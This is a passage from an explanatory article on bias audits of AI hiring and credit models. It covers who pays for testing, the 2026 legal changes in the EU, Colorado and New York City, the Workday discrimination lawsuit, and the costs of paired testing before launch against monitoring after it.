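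Who pays for an audit also affects what it examines. In research funded by pymetrics, outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could publish less welcome results because their agreement gave the company no veto. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, much as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

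Applicants are the worst people to charge for this testing. A rejected applicant never sees what the network would have decided on an altered version of their letter, and can't pay to find out.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly moved away from compulsory testing this year, or postponed it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools and systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness, to manage risks and document their models. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The amendments also make one kind of testing easier by letting providers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such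 as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. The 2024 version would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is close to Hand's standard. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law, signed on 14 May, removes that duty. It also drops the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but keeps duties to inform people and store records. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for a human review in some cases but can't sue under the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

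New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't cover loans, and employers have a good deal of freedom to decide whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this freedom has limited the law's effect. They also point out that the city lets a vendor pool data from several employers for the audit, and that the official example appears to combine all the data in one calculation. An audit of pymetrics done that way would have found recommendation rates that met the four-fifths rule.

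A lawsuit may do more than any of these laws to decide who pays. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies. The plaintiffs say the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims proceed, including one that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. Workday denies the claims and says it rigorously tests its products.

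More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, so a court would have to examine responsibility job by job. Lin will hear the motion on 9 March 2027 and hasn't ruled on whether the software discriminates. When she first allowed the group in 2025, she accepted that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score and screen applicants.

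If Workday's view wins in California, the cost of testing will fall mainly on thousands of employers. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, already tells its members that they remain accountable for hiring decisions made with AI. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Whichever side wins, an employer who can't blame the software has a good reason to demand test results from the vendor before buying the software.

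### Before launch or after

Some companies would rather launch first and monitor the results. The great advantage of monitoring is that it covers real applicants and real prompts, including combinations of features that no tester would have tried. It can also find gaps like those Bommasani and colleagues found.

However, monitoring is slow. Suppose the bank with 4,000 applicants a year from the affected group and 16,000 others approves about 64% of them. Without pairs, differences between applicants add so much noise that the bank needs decisions on about 2,500 members of the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points. That takes seven or eight months, and by then about 75 people have been refused a loan because of the bias. Before launch, 870 pairs would give the bank the same chance of detecting an effect of that size, if the two decisions differ in 10% of the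 pairs. Those decisions would cost about $9 and harm nobody. The pairs also rule out differences in income as the cause.

Monitoring also needs data that companies often don't have. Most pymetrics applicants never stated their race. Workday says the data from its age discrimination case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. A bank is even less likely to know its customers' religion, but it can write a religion into a test letter.

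The two methods can overlap. For a few months before launch, the bank can run the model on every new application while human loan officers still make the decisions. At half a cent each, 5,000 applications cost $25. The bank then has outcomes for real applicants before using the model to refuse anyone, and can compare them by branch and by product. After launch, it can run a thousand new pairs through the system every month for $10 to $20, which would show within weeks whether an update had changed how the model treats the features on the bank's list.
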